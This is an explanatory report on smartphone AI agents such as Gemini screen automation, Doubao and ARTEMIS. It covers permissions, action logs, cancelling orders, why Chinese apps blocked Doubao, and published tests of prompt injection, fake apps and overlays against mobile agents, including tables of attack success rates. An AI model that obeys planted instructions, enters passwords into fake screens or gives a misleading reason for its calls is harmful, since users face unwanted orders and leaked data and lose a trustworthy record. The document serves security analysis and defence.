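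The notification's buttons would also need different rules on a locked phone. "Stop task" should work without a fingerprint, because the worst result of a mistaken stop is usually an unfinished order. "View progress" and "Take control" should require the user to unlock the phone. Otherwise, a thief could open the agent's display and use the grocery account. Google hasn't explained how these buttons behave when the phone is locked.

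These rules are harder to apply to scheduled tasks. If an agent reorders groceries every Sunday at 7 a.m., the phone will usually be locked, and the code from March wouldn't let it start a session. But the same code has a label for app functions that run on a schedule, and the checks utzcoz lists before a function call don't include whether the phone is unlocked. A shop that offered `reorderGroceries` might therefore receive the order while the user was asleep, with no screen to watch.

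### Showing whether a person or an agent acted

A user who wakes up to a £62 order they don't recognise needs a record of what happened. A family member could have placed the order, or the agent could have placed it after misreading a request. The shop's record may not show which, because either way the order came from the user's account and phone.

Android already kept part of such a record in March. According to utzcoz, it had a seven-day history of calls to app functions. The table compares that history with what someone might need in a dispute over the groceries.

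| Question | What the history contained |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The agent's package name, which Android verifies |
| Which app did it use? | The app's package name |
| When did it act? | The time and duration of the call |
| Why did it act? | A label, such as a user's request or a scheduled task |
| Which conversation led to it? | A link to the conversation, and an identifier that groups related calls |
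| What did it ask the app to do? | Nothing |
| What did the user approve? | Nothing |
| What was the result? | Nothing |

The history could show that Gemini called the grocery app at 7 a.m. on Sunday, but not that it placed an order or how much it spent. The identifier for related calls would help connect the order with the text message sent to the flatmate.

The explanation for each call is also less reliable than the agent's identity, because Android checks which app is making the call but the agent supplies the label that gives the reason. An agent following a planted instruction could describe its call as the user's request, perhaps because it mistook the instruction for part of the task.

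For Computer Control, utzcoz found a list of the apps that agents were currently operating, but no lasting history of their taps. A useful record would have to show whether the user or the agent took each action, because both can operate the app in one session. If Gemini fills the basket and the user then takes control and presses the order button, the log should show who did what. Android could probably tell their touches apart, since the user's arrive through the mirrored display's own touchscreen.

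The record should also contain the user's original request, the details of any confirmation, and the shop's order number. Without the request, someone checking the record might see that the agent bought steak but not whether anyone had asked for it. The operating system should keep the record, because an agent that misunderstood the task may also misreport what it did.

A detailed log would reveal what the user bought and whom they messaged, so privacy is a reason to delete it quickly. But seven days may be too short for someone who first notices the order on a monthly bank statement. Google's planned Privacy Dashboard would show which assistants had been active over the previous 24 hours, according to Technobaboy, which is too short a period to help with an order from last week. One compromise would be to delete the screenshots after a day and keep a short receipt for each purchase for several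 months.

### Cancelling a grocery order

Gemini normally leaves the user to press the final button when ordering, but another assistant might place orders itself. If a user asks it to reorder last week's groceries and then remembers that they are going away, whether they can still cancel depends on how far the agent has got with the order.

If the user presses "Stop task" while the agent is still filling the basket, the agent places no order and the user pays nothing. But the items may stay in the basket, as Google warns for Gemini's unfinished orders. The user could later buy them by accident unless they empty the basket.

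The worst moment to stop the agent is just after it has pressed the order button. The request may have reached the shop, but the virtual display may close before the app shows a confirmation, so the user can't tell whether the order went through. They should check the app's order list before trying again, or they could buy the groceries twice.

Stopping the agent after the shop has accepted the order doesn't cancel it. The user has to cancel with the shop, which may refuse if it has already packed the food. If the agent has also texted the flatmate, the user needs to send a correction. Google holds users responsible for Gemini's purchases, so they can't assume that Google will pay for the mistake.

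To stop the agent from ordering again, the user can choose "Do not allow" for screen automation. This should block new sessions, but Google doesn't say whether it ends one already running. In the code from March, Android checked the user's approval when the assistant requested a session, and utzcoz doesn't list withdrawn approval among the events that close one. It is therefore safer to press "Stop task" before changing the setting.

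Gemini can still use Connected Apps when screen automation is off, so the user may need to disconnect the grocery shop separately. App functions have their own permissions. According to utzcoz, a user's refusal overrides any access that the phone maker granted in advance. An agent can also give up its own access to an app, and could do so after every order, but a careless or compromised one might never do it.

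On a work phone, an employer can also withdraw an agent's access. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says administrators turn off automation with an existing policy that controls app streaming to nearby devices. An employer who wants to block agents may therefore have to block app streaming too.

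## Which designs phone makers have adopted, 2024 to 2026

Google and ByteDance have both released agents that run apps on a virtual display and leave most payments to the user, but they started with different levels of access. Gemini has to request a session from Android in apps that Google has listed. The first version of ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant held a system permission to send taps to any app. Within days of its release in December 2025, several of China's largest apps had stopped working with it.

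On Android, most of the narrower designs reached users only in 2026. Google previewed AppFunctions in November 2024, but Gemini's screen automation didn't reach phones until March 2026.

The table compares these two built-in agents with two tools that are not built into the phone. OpenAI is working on features that would let ChatGPT make calls and read the screen, and Google's ARTEMIS lets an agent on a computer operate a connected phone.

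| | Gemini screen automation | Doubao Mobile Assistant | ChatGPT's phone features | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Beta | Shipped | Found in code | Shipped as open-source software |
| Route to apps | Taps in apps on Google's list | Taps in apps that ByteDance's rules allow | Calls, texts, contacts, media controls and screen reading | Taps in any app |
| Permission | Computer Control, plus the user's consent | INJECT_EVENTS in the first version | Ordinary Android permissions and notification access | USB debugging and an accessibility service |
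| Display | Virtual | Virtual in the first version | The user's own screen | The phone's own screen |
| Confirmation | The user places the order | The user completes most payments and identity checks | The user allows each kind of access | One mode checks that a tap will hit its target |
| Data processing | Screenshots go to Google | Screenshots go to ByteDance | ChatGPT reads the screen afresh for each question | Screenshots go to the model the developer chooses |
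| Availability | Five countries, selected phones | China, two Nubia phones | Unreleased | Android phones with USB debugging, and emulators |

### Gemini's growing list of apps

Google previewed screen automation on 25 February 2026 for the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26, in the United States and Korea. According to Siddiqui, it reached the Galaxy S26 in March and the Pixel 10 later. It worked with six apps: Uber, Lyft, Uber Eats, DoorDash, Grubhub and Starbucks.

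In May, *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) announced that Google would extend Gemini's tasks beyond food and taxis and let users start a task from whatever was on the screen. In one example, the user holds down the power button over a grocery list in a notes app and asks Gemini to fill a basket. This saves typing, but if someone else wrote the list, their text reaches the model along with the user's request.

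Shroff (2026) announced in *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026* that by July Gemini supported more than 40 apps across the United States and Korea. The new uses included restaurant bookings, travel and event tickets. Gemini also added support for Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold8 and Flip8. Shroff told users they could close the phone and let Gemini carry on in the background, so closing a folding phone is not a reliable way to stop a task.

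Google expanded the feature to the UK, India and Japan on 10 November, though it was still a beta for adults, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*. The same day, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that the wider set of Gemini features was coming to the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27. The Pixel 11 and several Samsung phones had received these features over the summer. Motorola is the third phone maker in the programme, and US pre-orders for its phone were due to open on 19 November.

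Samsung's phones use the same app list as Google's. Siddiqui found identical copies on a Galaxy S26 Ultra and on two older Pixels that don't support screen automation. The list contained 106 apps on 10 November and 114 two days later, on a newer version of Android. Most of the additions were for Australia and Canada, where Google hasn't launched the feature. Nine of the 114 were regional apps for India, and 13 were mainly for Japan, according to HelenTech's *Gemini、タスク自動化の対象は現時点で 114 アプリ、日本向けは 13 アプリが確認* (2026).

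A longer list makes Gemini more useful but weakens the list as a security limit. In March, an agent that followed a planted instruction could at most have ordered a taxi, a meal or a coffee. The list now includes Slack, Microsoft Teams and Evernote, where the user may keep confidential material and other people can write text that the agent may read. However, Gemini can't yet operate every app on the list.

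Google sends the list to phones from its servers, so it can add an app without updating Android and could presumably remove one quickly after an attack. Screen automation began before Android 17, but phones still on Android 16 don't receive the list. On those phones, the limit on apps presumably comes from Gemini or Google's servers.

Siddiqui also tested a food order in the Indian app Zomato. Gemini got past a screen about dark mode, found the restaurant and the dish, chose a portion size and added a free dessert. It then left the payment to Siddiqui. Gemini still hands over to the user at checkout after its expansion from six apps to more than a hundred.

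Brooks promised that Gemini's app automation "only acts on your command", but that promise doesn't cover everything Gemini may do on the phone. Grush (2026), in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, describes a separate feature called Proactive Assistance, which reads notifications, emails and screenshots to anticipate what the user needs. It can perform some tasks automatically, such as sending a weekly recap to a manager.

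### The first Doubao phone

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, released the Nubia M153 with a preview of Doubao built in on 1 December 2025, for 3,499 yuan (about $495). *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) described it as available only to developers and people in the industry. All 30,000 phones sold out on the day of release, according to the Chinese business commentary *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (青风, 2026).

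The agent's taps relied on a permission called INJECT_EVENTS. An ordinary Android app can send simulated touches only to its own windows. With INJECT_EVENTS, it can send them to any window, and the target app receives them much as it would touches from a finger. Android generally reserves the permission for software signed with the phone maker's private key. ByteDance could not have obtained it through an app that users installed themselves, so it needed ZTE's cooperation.

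Zou and colleagues describe Doubao and Honor's YOYO as privileged system components that capture the screen through private interfaces and inject touches directly. Neither agent needs an accessibility service or a connected computer. Doubao also had permission to capture protected windows but appears not to have used it.

Like Gemini, Doubao ran target apps on a virtual display, so the user could do something else during a task. But the INJECT_EVENTS permission itself doesn't confine taps to one display or to a list of apps. Android's list of allowed apps would keep a misdirected Gemini out of a bank app that isn't on it, but users of the first Doubao phone had to rely on ByteDance's model or its other software to block the agent from using such an app.

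ByteDance denied any malicious hacking. According to Li and colleagues, it said Doubao used INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent. Such consent is a weaker protection than Computer Control's dialog, because Android doesn't normally ask the user before each use of a permission like INJECT_EVENTS. ByteDance's own software had to request consent, and a flaw in that software could have let Doubao use the permission without asking.

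### Why apps blocked Doubao

Apps began restricting Doubao almost immediately. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, reported an abnormal login environment and logged users out when they tried to run it with Doubao. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to turn the assistant off before continuing. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payments service Alipay also blocked the phone. Within days, ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

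WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action against Doubao and that its existing security controls might have reacted. This is plausible, since a thief might also use software that presses buttons inside other apps to empty an account. Even if the first block was automatic, Tencent didn't regard it as a mistake. According to 青风, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, later told staff that the company opposed recording users' screens and sending the recordings to the cloud, and compared the method to black-market tools.

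The banks had a good security reason for their warnings. Sacks explains that they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. They also had less to lose commercially than a shopping site that sells advertising. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Doubao opened counterfeit apps and forwarded a verification code, which supports the banks' caution.

Privacy was another concern. In a video that circulated on Chinese social media, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. If the video was accurate, information from the phone's screen had probably passed through ByteDance's servers. ByteDance denied keeping the information or training on it, and the video wouldn't prove otherwise.

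Commercial motives also help explain the blocking, since agents can bypass apps' advertising. Sacks reports that Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security company Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that internet companies regard user data as their lifeline.

WeChat's later dealings with phone makers are the best evidence of a commercial motive. According to 青风, WeChat has agreed to work with Huawei, Xiaomi and others through agent-to-agent requests, but not with ByteDance. The phone's assistant sends a request to WeChat's own agent, so it doesn't need to capture WeChat's screen. Ma's objection to uploading screens would not apply to ByteDance if it used the same method. 青风 says WeChat excluded ByteDance because it is a direct competitor.

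However, Sacks notes that shortly before the Doubao dispute, WeChat users reported that Tencent might have blocked Huawei's assistant from starting calls. Tencent may therefore have resisted this kind of control even from companies it was willing to work with. Security seems to explain most of the banks' response, while WeChat and Taobao had both security and commercial reasons for theirs.

On the day the phone launched, a Chinese industry committee on cloud computing standards issued guidelines prohibiting agents from imitating the user to get round an app's verification. The committee favoured dual authorisation, which requires permission from both the user and the app, but acknowledged that a robust system would take time to build.

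### Doubao's second version

ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao on 14 September 2026. It went on sale two days later on the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which starts at 5,999 yuan, and ByteDance also offered it to owners of the M153. 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026) reports that ByteDance now divides the agent's permitted actions into levels. The company also acknowledged that the technology for operating apps through their screens was still immature.

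A new side button reads the user's fingerprint and wakes the assistant without a separate unlocking step. Doubao also uses the button to check the user's identity before sensitive actions such as payments, according to *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (辰纹, 2026). A misdirected agent can't supply a fingerprint or a palm print.

The biggest change was SAEP, a protocol that lets an app specify which screen automation it allows. *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行* (吕, 2026) explains that an app can prohibit all automation or only particular actions, such as posting, deleting, entering prize draws or claiming benefits. For example, a grocery app could let Doubao fill a basket but not collect coupons.

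During SAEP's initial 30-day notice period, Doubao operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers had agreed. Afterwards, if a developer had neither replied to ByteDance's email nor made a declaration, Doubao could start operating the developer's app, depending on how risky ByteDance considered it. National Business Daily's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) reports that ByteDance promised Doubao would never operate an app whose developer had refused.

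These rules give developers more control than Google's guide to Computer Control describes. A bank, for example, can refuse Doubao access without having to detect its taps. The default after the notice period is the weak point, because a small grocer who missed the email could end up with an agent in their app without agreeing to it. Rules for particular actions also depend on Doubao recognising what each tap will do.

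Reports disagree about how much the second phone's technology changed. 青风 says the phone abandoned simulated taps in favour of direct connections between agents and apps. National Business Daily says Doubao still takes screenshots and simulates taps. SAEP would make little sense if it didn't. The second phone probably combines both methods. Doubao still needs INJECT_EVENTS or something similarly powerful to tap inside other companies' apps, so SAEP limits how Doubao uses its authority more than it reduces that authority.

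The second phone could do less in other companies' apps than was promised for the first. When 吕 asked for a hot latte, Doubao could not order through Taobao or the shopping app JD.com. It suggested ByteDance's own Douyin instead, chose a Luckin Coffee shop there and left the payment to 吕. It declined to answer a WeChat message because the account might be banned. It also refused to book train tickets, which require an identity document, but it listed suitable trains.

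Taxi rides worked better because the ride company Caocao had agreed to take part. Once users turn on password-free payment for Caocao in Doubao, they can order a ride by asking for one. Users normally have to finish payments themselves, but here they appear to approve the charges once in advance. A malicious instruction that reached the agent could perhaps make it order a taxi without a further payment check.

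On 8 October, 楷楷 (2026) reported in *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* that Doubao still couldn't order food through Taobao, Meituan or JD.com, or like posts on WeChat. Some users said that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had logged them out. The notice period still had about a week to run, so this was an early test of SAEP, but it does show that ByteDance's rules had not persuaded many large companies to opt in. The rules also favoured ByteDance's own services, since Doubao sent a coffee order to Douyin when it couldn't use competing shops.

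### Other Chinese phone makers

Several Chinese phones have used accessibility services for their agents. Sacks describes a study of six phones by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank connected to a Chinese media group. The assistants used these services to read everything on the screen and perform actions without notifying the user. They could see chat logs and bank card passwords.

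The phones differed in how long this access lasted. Some turned accessibility off when the task ended, but others turned it on to order a taxi through the Didi app and left it on afterwards. Turning it off stops the agent from reading the user's messages the next day, though it doesn't limit what the agent can see during the task. Phone makers can easily make this improvement because it doesn't require any help from apps.

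Honor's YOYO uses privileged system access, according to Zou and colleagues. They tested only Doubao, so their results don't show whether YOYO has the same weaknesses. Honor released MagicOS 11, a new version of its software, on 15 September 2026, and 吕 reports that YOYO can now carry out tasks of more than 100 steps. A user can't reasonably approve every step of such a task, so YOYO's safety depends heavily on which steps it stops at and which apps it can enter.

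Huawei has upgraded its assistant, Xiaoyi, to what 吕 calls a system-level agent in HarmonyOS 7. Huawei develops HarmonyOS, so it can decide what permissions its agent needs. OPPO has added Alibaba's Qwen models to its assistant to interpret images, and vivo has worked with the chip maker MediaTek on a camera agent that runs on the phone. These descriptions cover features, and a "system-level" agent could have broad or narrow permissions.

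WeChat's agreements with Huawei and Xiaomi suggest a narrower approach. If the phone's assistant asks WeChat to send the flatmate a delivery time, WeChat's agent can find the contact and send the text without showing the assistant any other conversations. WeChat can also refuse requests it considers unsafe or bad for its business. The AI company StepFun has partnered with Meituan, Alipay and Didi for its own agent phone. It announced the phone in July but had not put it into mass production by mid-September.

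China's phone market makes a common system difficult. Sacks says Google's services are blocked there, so each maker supplies its own app store, assistant and other services on top of Android. A grocery shop may therefore have to deal with Honor, OPPO and vivo separately. A protocol like SAEP could spare the shop that work if other makers adopted it, but they may hesitate to follow rules written by ByteDance.

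### Apple's Siri

Apple's App Intents framework already lets developers choose which actions Siri can take in their apps through it. The framework does not let Siri read a grocery app's order page or press its buttons.

Siri can't reorder through App Intents in an app whose developer hasn't declared a reordering action. Gemini could still attempt the same order through the app's screen if Google had added the shop to its list. Siri can do less this way, but an attacker who plants an instruction also has fewer ways to misuse it. App Intents predates the recent wave of phone agents, so narrow access to apps doesn't depend on new research.

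### Agents from outside the phone

An independent company can't use Computer Control or obtain INJECT_EVENTS, so its agent needs another way to get access to the phone. OpenAI appears to be using permissions that Android offers to ordinary apps. In *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) report finding unreleased features in the ChatGPT app on 27 November. The code describes requests to look up contacts, read the call history, place calls, and read and send text messages.

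ChatGPT could also pause music or skip tracks using Android's notification access. This permission is broader than the task needs, because an app with notification access can usually read other apps' notifications. Another feature would read the current screen again each time the user asked about it. A setting called `allowedWhileLocked` suggests that ChatGPT's always-on agents, called Dots, might work on a locked phone.

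The code Mehta and AssembleDebug found doesn't show ChatGPT tapping buttons in other apps. ChatGPT could text the flatmate but couldn't reorder the groceries through the shop's screen. The user could also allow calls but refuse access to texts, which is more selective than the single switch for an accessibility service. But each permission still gives wide access. Permission to read text messages covers every conversation on the phone and may include login codes. OpenAI could change or drop these features before release.

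Google's ARTEMIS gives outside agents far more power. Legouge's *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu* (2026) reports that Claude, Codex and OpenClaw can use it to control a real phone. Google released the software on 9 September, according to King of Computer Media's *Google open-sources ARTEMIS* (2026). Google presents it mainly as a tool for testing apps, but also demonstrates everyday tasks.

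To use Google's ARTEMIS, the user turns on USB debugging and connects the phone to a computer, according to the project's guide. On the first task, ARTEMIS installs an accessibility service that reads the screen layout. An agent on the computer then sends tasks through the Model Context Protocol. The phone shows a notification while the service is running, and the user can remove the service with one command.

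ARTEMIS has a slower mode that checks each action against the live screen before performing it, and a faster mode that omits this check. The check can prevent a tap from landing on a pop-up that has just appeared. It doesn't check whether the user wanted the tap, so an agent that had chosen the wrong order could still place it.

Unlike Computer Control, ARTEMIS doesn't limit the agent to a list of approved apps. This makes sense for a developer testing an app on a spare phone with a test account, but it is much riskier on a phone logged in to the user's bank. The Google store's ban on such agents doesn't cover ARTEMIS, which comes through GitHub, a code-sharing site, and requires a computer. This setup will put off most casual users, but it doesn't reduce the agent's access once it is connected.

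Other tools work the same way. Anthropic's *Android-MCP* (2026), an entry in its directory of add-ons for Claude, describes a connector that uses ADB and Android's accessibility interface. Anthropic's own agent, Claude Duet, doesn't control the handset. Grush reports that it runs on a separate virtual machine, as Meta's Muse does, and asks the user before sending messages or signing documents. It can pass information to some phone apps, for example by entering a destination in Google Maps, but can't change the phone's system settings. Duet was open only to invited subscribers in November.

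### Which controls have caught on

The most common control in these products is leaving payment to the user. Gemini does this at checkout, and Doubao does it for most purchases. This control is easy to adopt because shopping apps already have a checkout page, and it protects the phone maker from blame for unwanted orders. Doubao's arrangement with Caocao shows how the control may weaken as companies try to make their agents more convenient.

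Google and ByteDance both use virtual displays, which let an agent work without taking over the user's screen. Limits on which apps an agent can enter have become more common since the first Doubao phone, but the two companies enforce them differently. Android checks which apps Gemini tries to enter, while Doubao is itself responsible for following the declarations that developers make through SAEP. Google's enforcement is stronger because it doesn't depend on the assistant.

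Few phone makers give developers a formal way to refuse an agent. SAEP provides one, and App Intents and AppFunctions have a similar effect because developers choose what their apps offer. But Google also lets Gemini operate listed apps without their developers' agreement. Permission for a single kind of action is also rare, because it works best when apps offer functions to agents, and most don't yet.

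Several of the most precise controls remain research prototypes. AgentSentry derives permissions from each request, CAPED masks screenshots before they leave the phone, and AOHP lets an agent use an address without reading it. Phone makers would find these harder to adopt than handing control to the user at checkout, because they depend on software that can interpret requests and recognise private information in thousands of apps. Aura's design, which gives each app a separate agent, is closer to adoption. WeChat's agreements with Huawei and Xiaomi follow a similar idea, but they don't include Aura's independent kernel, which checks requests between agents.

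## Risks that remain compared with full accessibility control

An attacker who misleads an agent with full accessibility control could use it in almost any app on the phone. The narrower designs prevent the agent from using most of those apps, but it can still misuse the apps it has permission to operate.

The table shows how three other designs change each risk compared with accessibility control. A scoped local display is a virtual display where the agent can enter only permitted apps, as in Computer Control.

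| Threat | Accessibility control | Scoped local display | Cloud phone | App functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious text | The agent can act on it in almost any app | Reduced: Android blocks unlisted apps, but the agent may obey the text in permitted ones | Reduced: the agent can reach only the accounts signed in there | Reduced: the agent reads less text and can only call the functions on offer |
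| Fake apps | The agent may open a copy and type a password into it | Removed where Android checks signing certificates, as Android 17 does | Moved: whoever installs the cloud phone's apps has to avoid fakes | Moved: a malicious app may describe its function misleadingly |
| False overlays | The agent may press whatever covers the real app | Unchanged in a test on Doubao's display; untested on Google's | Reduced: an app on the handset can't draw on the remote screen | Removed: the agent doesn't use the screen |
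| Harmful actions inside an allowed app | The agent can do anything the user can | Unchanged: the agent uses the same account and buttons | Unchanged: the account is the same | Reduced: the developer decides which actions to offer |
| Leaks between allowed apps | The agent can carry data between any two apps | Reduced: fewer apps are open to it, but data can still pass between them | Reduced between apps, but the cloud operator may see the data too | Reduced: the agent has only what the functions return |
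| Compromise of the assistant | The attacker gains nearly the whole phone | Reduced: Android still enforces its limits, but the assistant's other permissions are exposed | Moved: the danger lies in the operator's servers and keys | Reduced: the attacker can call only the functions open to the assistant |
| Plain mistakes | A wrong tap can land in any app | Slightly reduced: calls and pop-ups interfere less, but the agent can still order the wrong food | Slightly reduced: the handset is safe, but a wrong order stands | Reduced: errors are clearer, but a repeated call can buy the food twice |

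Harmful actions inside an allowed app are the hardest to prevent, and only app functions take away some of the agent's powers there.

The table also covers each design separately, but a real assistant such as Gemini may combine several, so an attack that fails through one may succeed through another.

### What the comparison rests on

Nobody appears to have published a direct security test of Computer Control or Gemini's screen automation as of early December 2026. The entries for a scoped local display therefore rest partly on the architecture described in Google's documents and Android's code. This is fairly good evidence that Android will keep an agent out of an unlisted app, because ordinary software makes that check, but it is a poor guide to how often Gemini would follow a planted instruction inside a listed app, which depends on the model.

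Google itself warns that Gemini's safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks.

Some test results for agents that work differently from Gemini depend on accessibility or debugging access, so those success rates can't be used to estimate Gemini's.

### Attacks from another app on the phone

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what a malicious app could do to an agent operating the same phone. It tests five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. In all five, a program on a computer controls the phone through ADB.

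The tests used GPT-4o with AppAgent, AppAgentX and MobA, Qwen3-VL with Mobile-Agent-v3, and AutoGLM's own model with Open-AutoGLM. They covered seven attacks, with 20 trials of each attack per agent, on phones running Android 14 and 15.

| Attack | Access the malicious app needed | Result | Could it carry over to Computer Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show text too faint for a person to notice | Permission to draw over other apps | Models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials | Perhaps, if the text can reach the virtual display |
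| Hide text where the phone's casing covers the picture | Permission to draw over other apps | All five agents read it | The hiding place has no purpose on a screen the user isn't watching |
| Cover an app with a fake login screen | Accessibility service | 20 of 20 for all five agents | Less likely, because Android blocks screens from unlisted apps |
| Alter a saved screenshot before the agent collects it | Storage access | 19 or 20 of 20 for four agents | No: the assistant reads the picture from memory |
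| Intercept text on its way to the keyboard | None | 20 of 20 for three agents | No: it depends on how these frameworks type |
| Read text as the agent enters it | Accessibility service | 20 of 20 for all five agents | Perhaps, if the service can observe the virtual display |
| Turn text on the phone into a command on the computer | Depends on how the text reaches the agent | 20 of 20 for four agents | No: Computer Control doesn't use a connected computer |

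Each framework was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks. Most of the failed attacks were blocked by small design choices. MobA, for example, sent its screenshots straight to the computer without saving them on the phone, so the malicious app had no file to alter.

In the tests of hidden text and altered screenshots, Zhang and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it read the planted text or recognised a planted picture, even if it didn't follow an instruction. The results therefore don't measure how often models would obey planted instructions.

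A separate demonstration combined several attacks against AppAgent. Hidden text made the agent wait before taking its next screenshot, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the picture. The agent then followed the altered picture and ran a harmless command on the computer. This shows that hidden text can change what an agent does, but one demonstration doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

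The fake login screen is a clearer case, because every agent tried to enter the user's details in every trial. The user had given the agent a password as part of the task. Users who type the password themselves, as Google advises, would keep it from the agent, but they would still enter it on the fake screen if they also mistook that screen for the real one.

Zhang and colleagues add that preinstalled agents have different permissions and need separate analysis. Their work is still relevant to users of independent agents, which often rely on debugging or accessibility access and so are open to several of these attacks.

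### Instructions in notes, messages and shops

An attacker doesn't always need an app on the phone. Deivasigamani and colleagues planted instructions in places such as web pages, calendar entries and contacts. They tested MobileRun in four configurations and Mobile-Use in one, each with the models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. They ran five trials of each combination, 420 in total. The table shows in how many trials the agent completed the attacker's goal.

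| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Overlay in the app in use | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Overlay from another app | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Accessibility tree only | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Web page | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
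| Calendar entry | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Grocery-list note | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contact's notes | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MobileRun's own guide to an app | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Total | 138 of 170 | 88 of 170 | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The software around a model seems to matter as much as the model itself. Qwen obeyed the note with the grocery list in 18 of 20 MobileRun trials but in none of five Mobile-Use trials. Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as the accessibility tree helped only sometimes. With Gemma, the average success rate fell from 89% to 62% in the mode that planned first, but rose from 85% to 90% in the faster mode.

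Some of these findings can't apply to Computer Control. The instruction in the accessibility tree works only on an agent that reads the tree. Google describes assistants that work from screenshots, although Android's code also lets them read the tree. The poisoned guide affects a feature that only MobileRun has.

The protection also depends on the attacker's goal. Apart from the poisoned guide, every attack aimed to get the phone's build number from the settings. In a Computer Control session, Android should stop the agent from opening the settings unless they are on its list of allowed apps. But the same planted text might still lead the agent to do something harmful in the app it was already using.

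*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents under conditions somewhat closer to screen automation. The agents worked from screenshots and returned positions to tap. The 142 tasks covered 13 Android apps, including email, messaging and a shopping app. Each task contained malicious content that the agent could encounter while working. The harms included sending data to the wrong person, buying something the user didn't want and changing the address on an order.

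The six agents carried out at least part of the attack in 40.4% to 66.9% of the tasks in which they reached the planted content. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 87 of 130 tasks. Chen and colleagues ran the model in a generic program without Gemini's confirmation steps or Android's list of apps, so they didn't test Google's product. The model is also a year old, and newer ones may resist more attacks.

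The lowest rates, 40.4% and 44.3%, came from two models built to operate screens. These models also failed to reach the malicious content in 53 and 36 tasks, so their rates may be low because they were less capable.

Defences that worked through the model helped only moderately. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 to distrust content in apps, the attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0%. Adding a scanner for malicious text and a check before each action reduced it only to 35.7%. Many of the planted instructions looked like ordinary app content, so the scanner had few obvious signs to detect. Cases where the agent resisted an attack but did not finish the user's task also rose from 2 to 24.

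All six agents were least likely to follow instructions when they appeared in results from external tools. This modestly supports using app functions, which return results in a similar way. However, only 22 of the 142 tasks used tools, and an app function could still return a seller's text along with the price.

### Fake apps and a false notice on Doubao

Zou and colleagues tested deception on the first version of Doubao. They call these tests case studies and give no success rates, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

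In one test, Doubao opened counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail instead of the real apps. An attacker could use a counterfeit app to collect a password or show the agent false messages. Android 17's certificate check should keep such apps out of Computer Control.

In another case, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email, which contained a phishing link. The agent tapped the link without checking where it led. When the link failed to open in the email app, Doubao copied the address, entered it in the browser and opened the potentially malicious site without warning the user.

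Doubao's persistence led it to open the browser for a task that needed only the email app, though it would have been useful if the user had wanted to visit the site. A session limited to the email app could have kept the agent out of the browser, unless the assistant was able to add the browser to the session.

In one test, a malicious app placed a false slow-network notice over Gmail, only on the agent's virtual display, and Doubao pressed the button in it. This shows that a virtual display isn't necessarily isolated from other apps. It doesn't show that any downloaded app can take over the agent, because the malicious app already held overlay and accessibility permissions, which would have let it read and press many things without Doubao's help.

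Computer Control restricts which apps can open their screens on its display, but this may not stop overlays, which appear differently from an app opening normally. Testing is needed to determine whether Android also prevents a malicious accessibility service from reading the display or drawing on it.

### A malicious grocery listing

Suppose the user asks the agent to reorder last week's groceries, but the usual milk is out of stock. The agent looks for a replacement and opens an outside seller's listing. The seller has included instructions for shopping assistants in a paragraph that resembles a notice from the shop.

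The agent is safest if it never reads the shop's screen. `reorderGroceries` would return an error because the milk is unavailable, and the agent could then ask the user what to do. If the agent instead switched to the shop's screen to find a replacement, it would lose this protection.

An agent could also separate the model that reads the listing from the model that decides what to do. Seip, Markovinović and Hein built such an agent for computers in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026). Its planning model receives only the parts of the screen that outsiders can't change. Everything else, including listings and reviews, goes to a second model that can't press anything and must respond in a fixed form, such as a date or a web address.

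The fixed form keeps a long instruction from reaching the planner, but an attacker can still substitute a false value of the same type, such as a web address that leads to a malicious site. Seip and colleagues therefore check each value against a source the attacker can't influence before the planner uses it. For the milk, the agent might compare the product's barcode with a trusted record of similar products.

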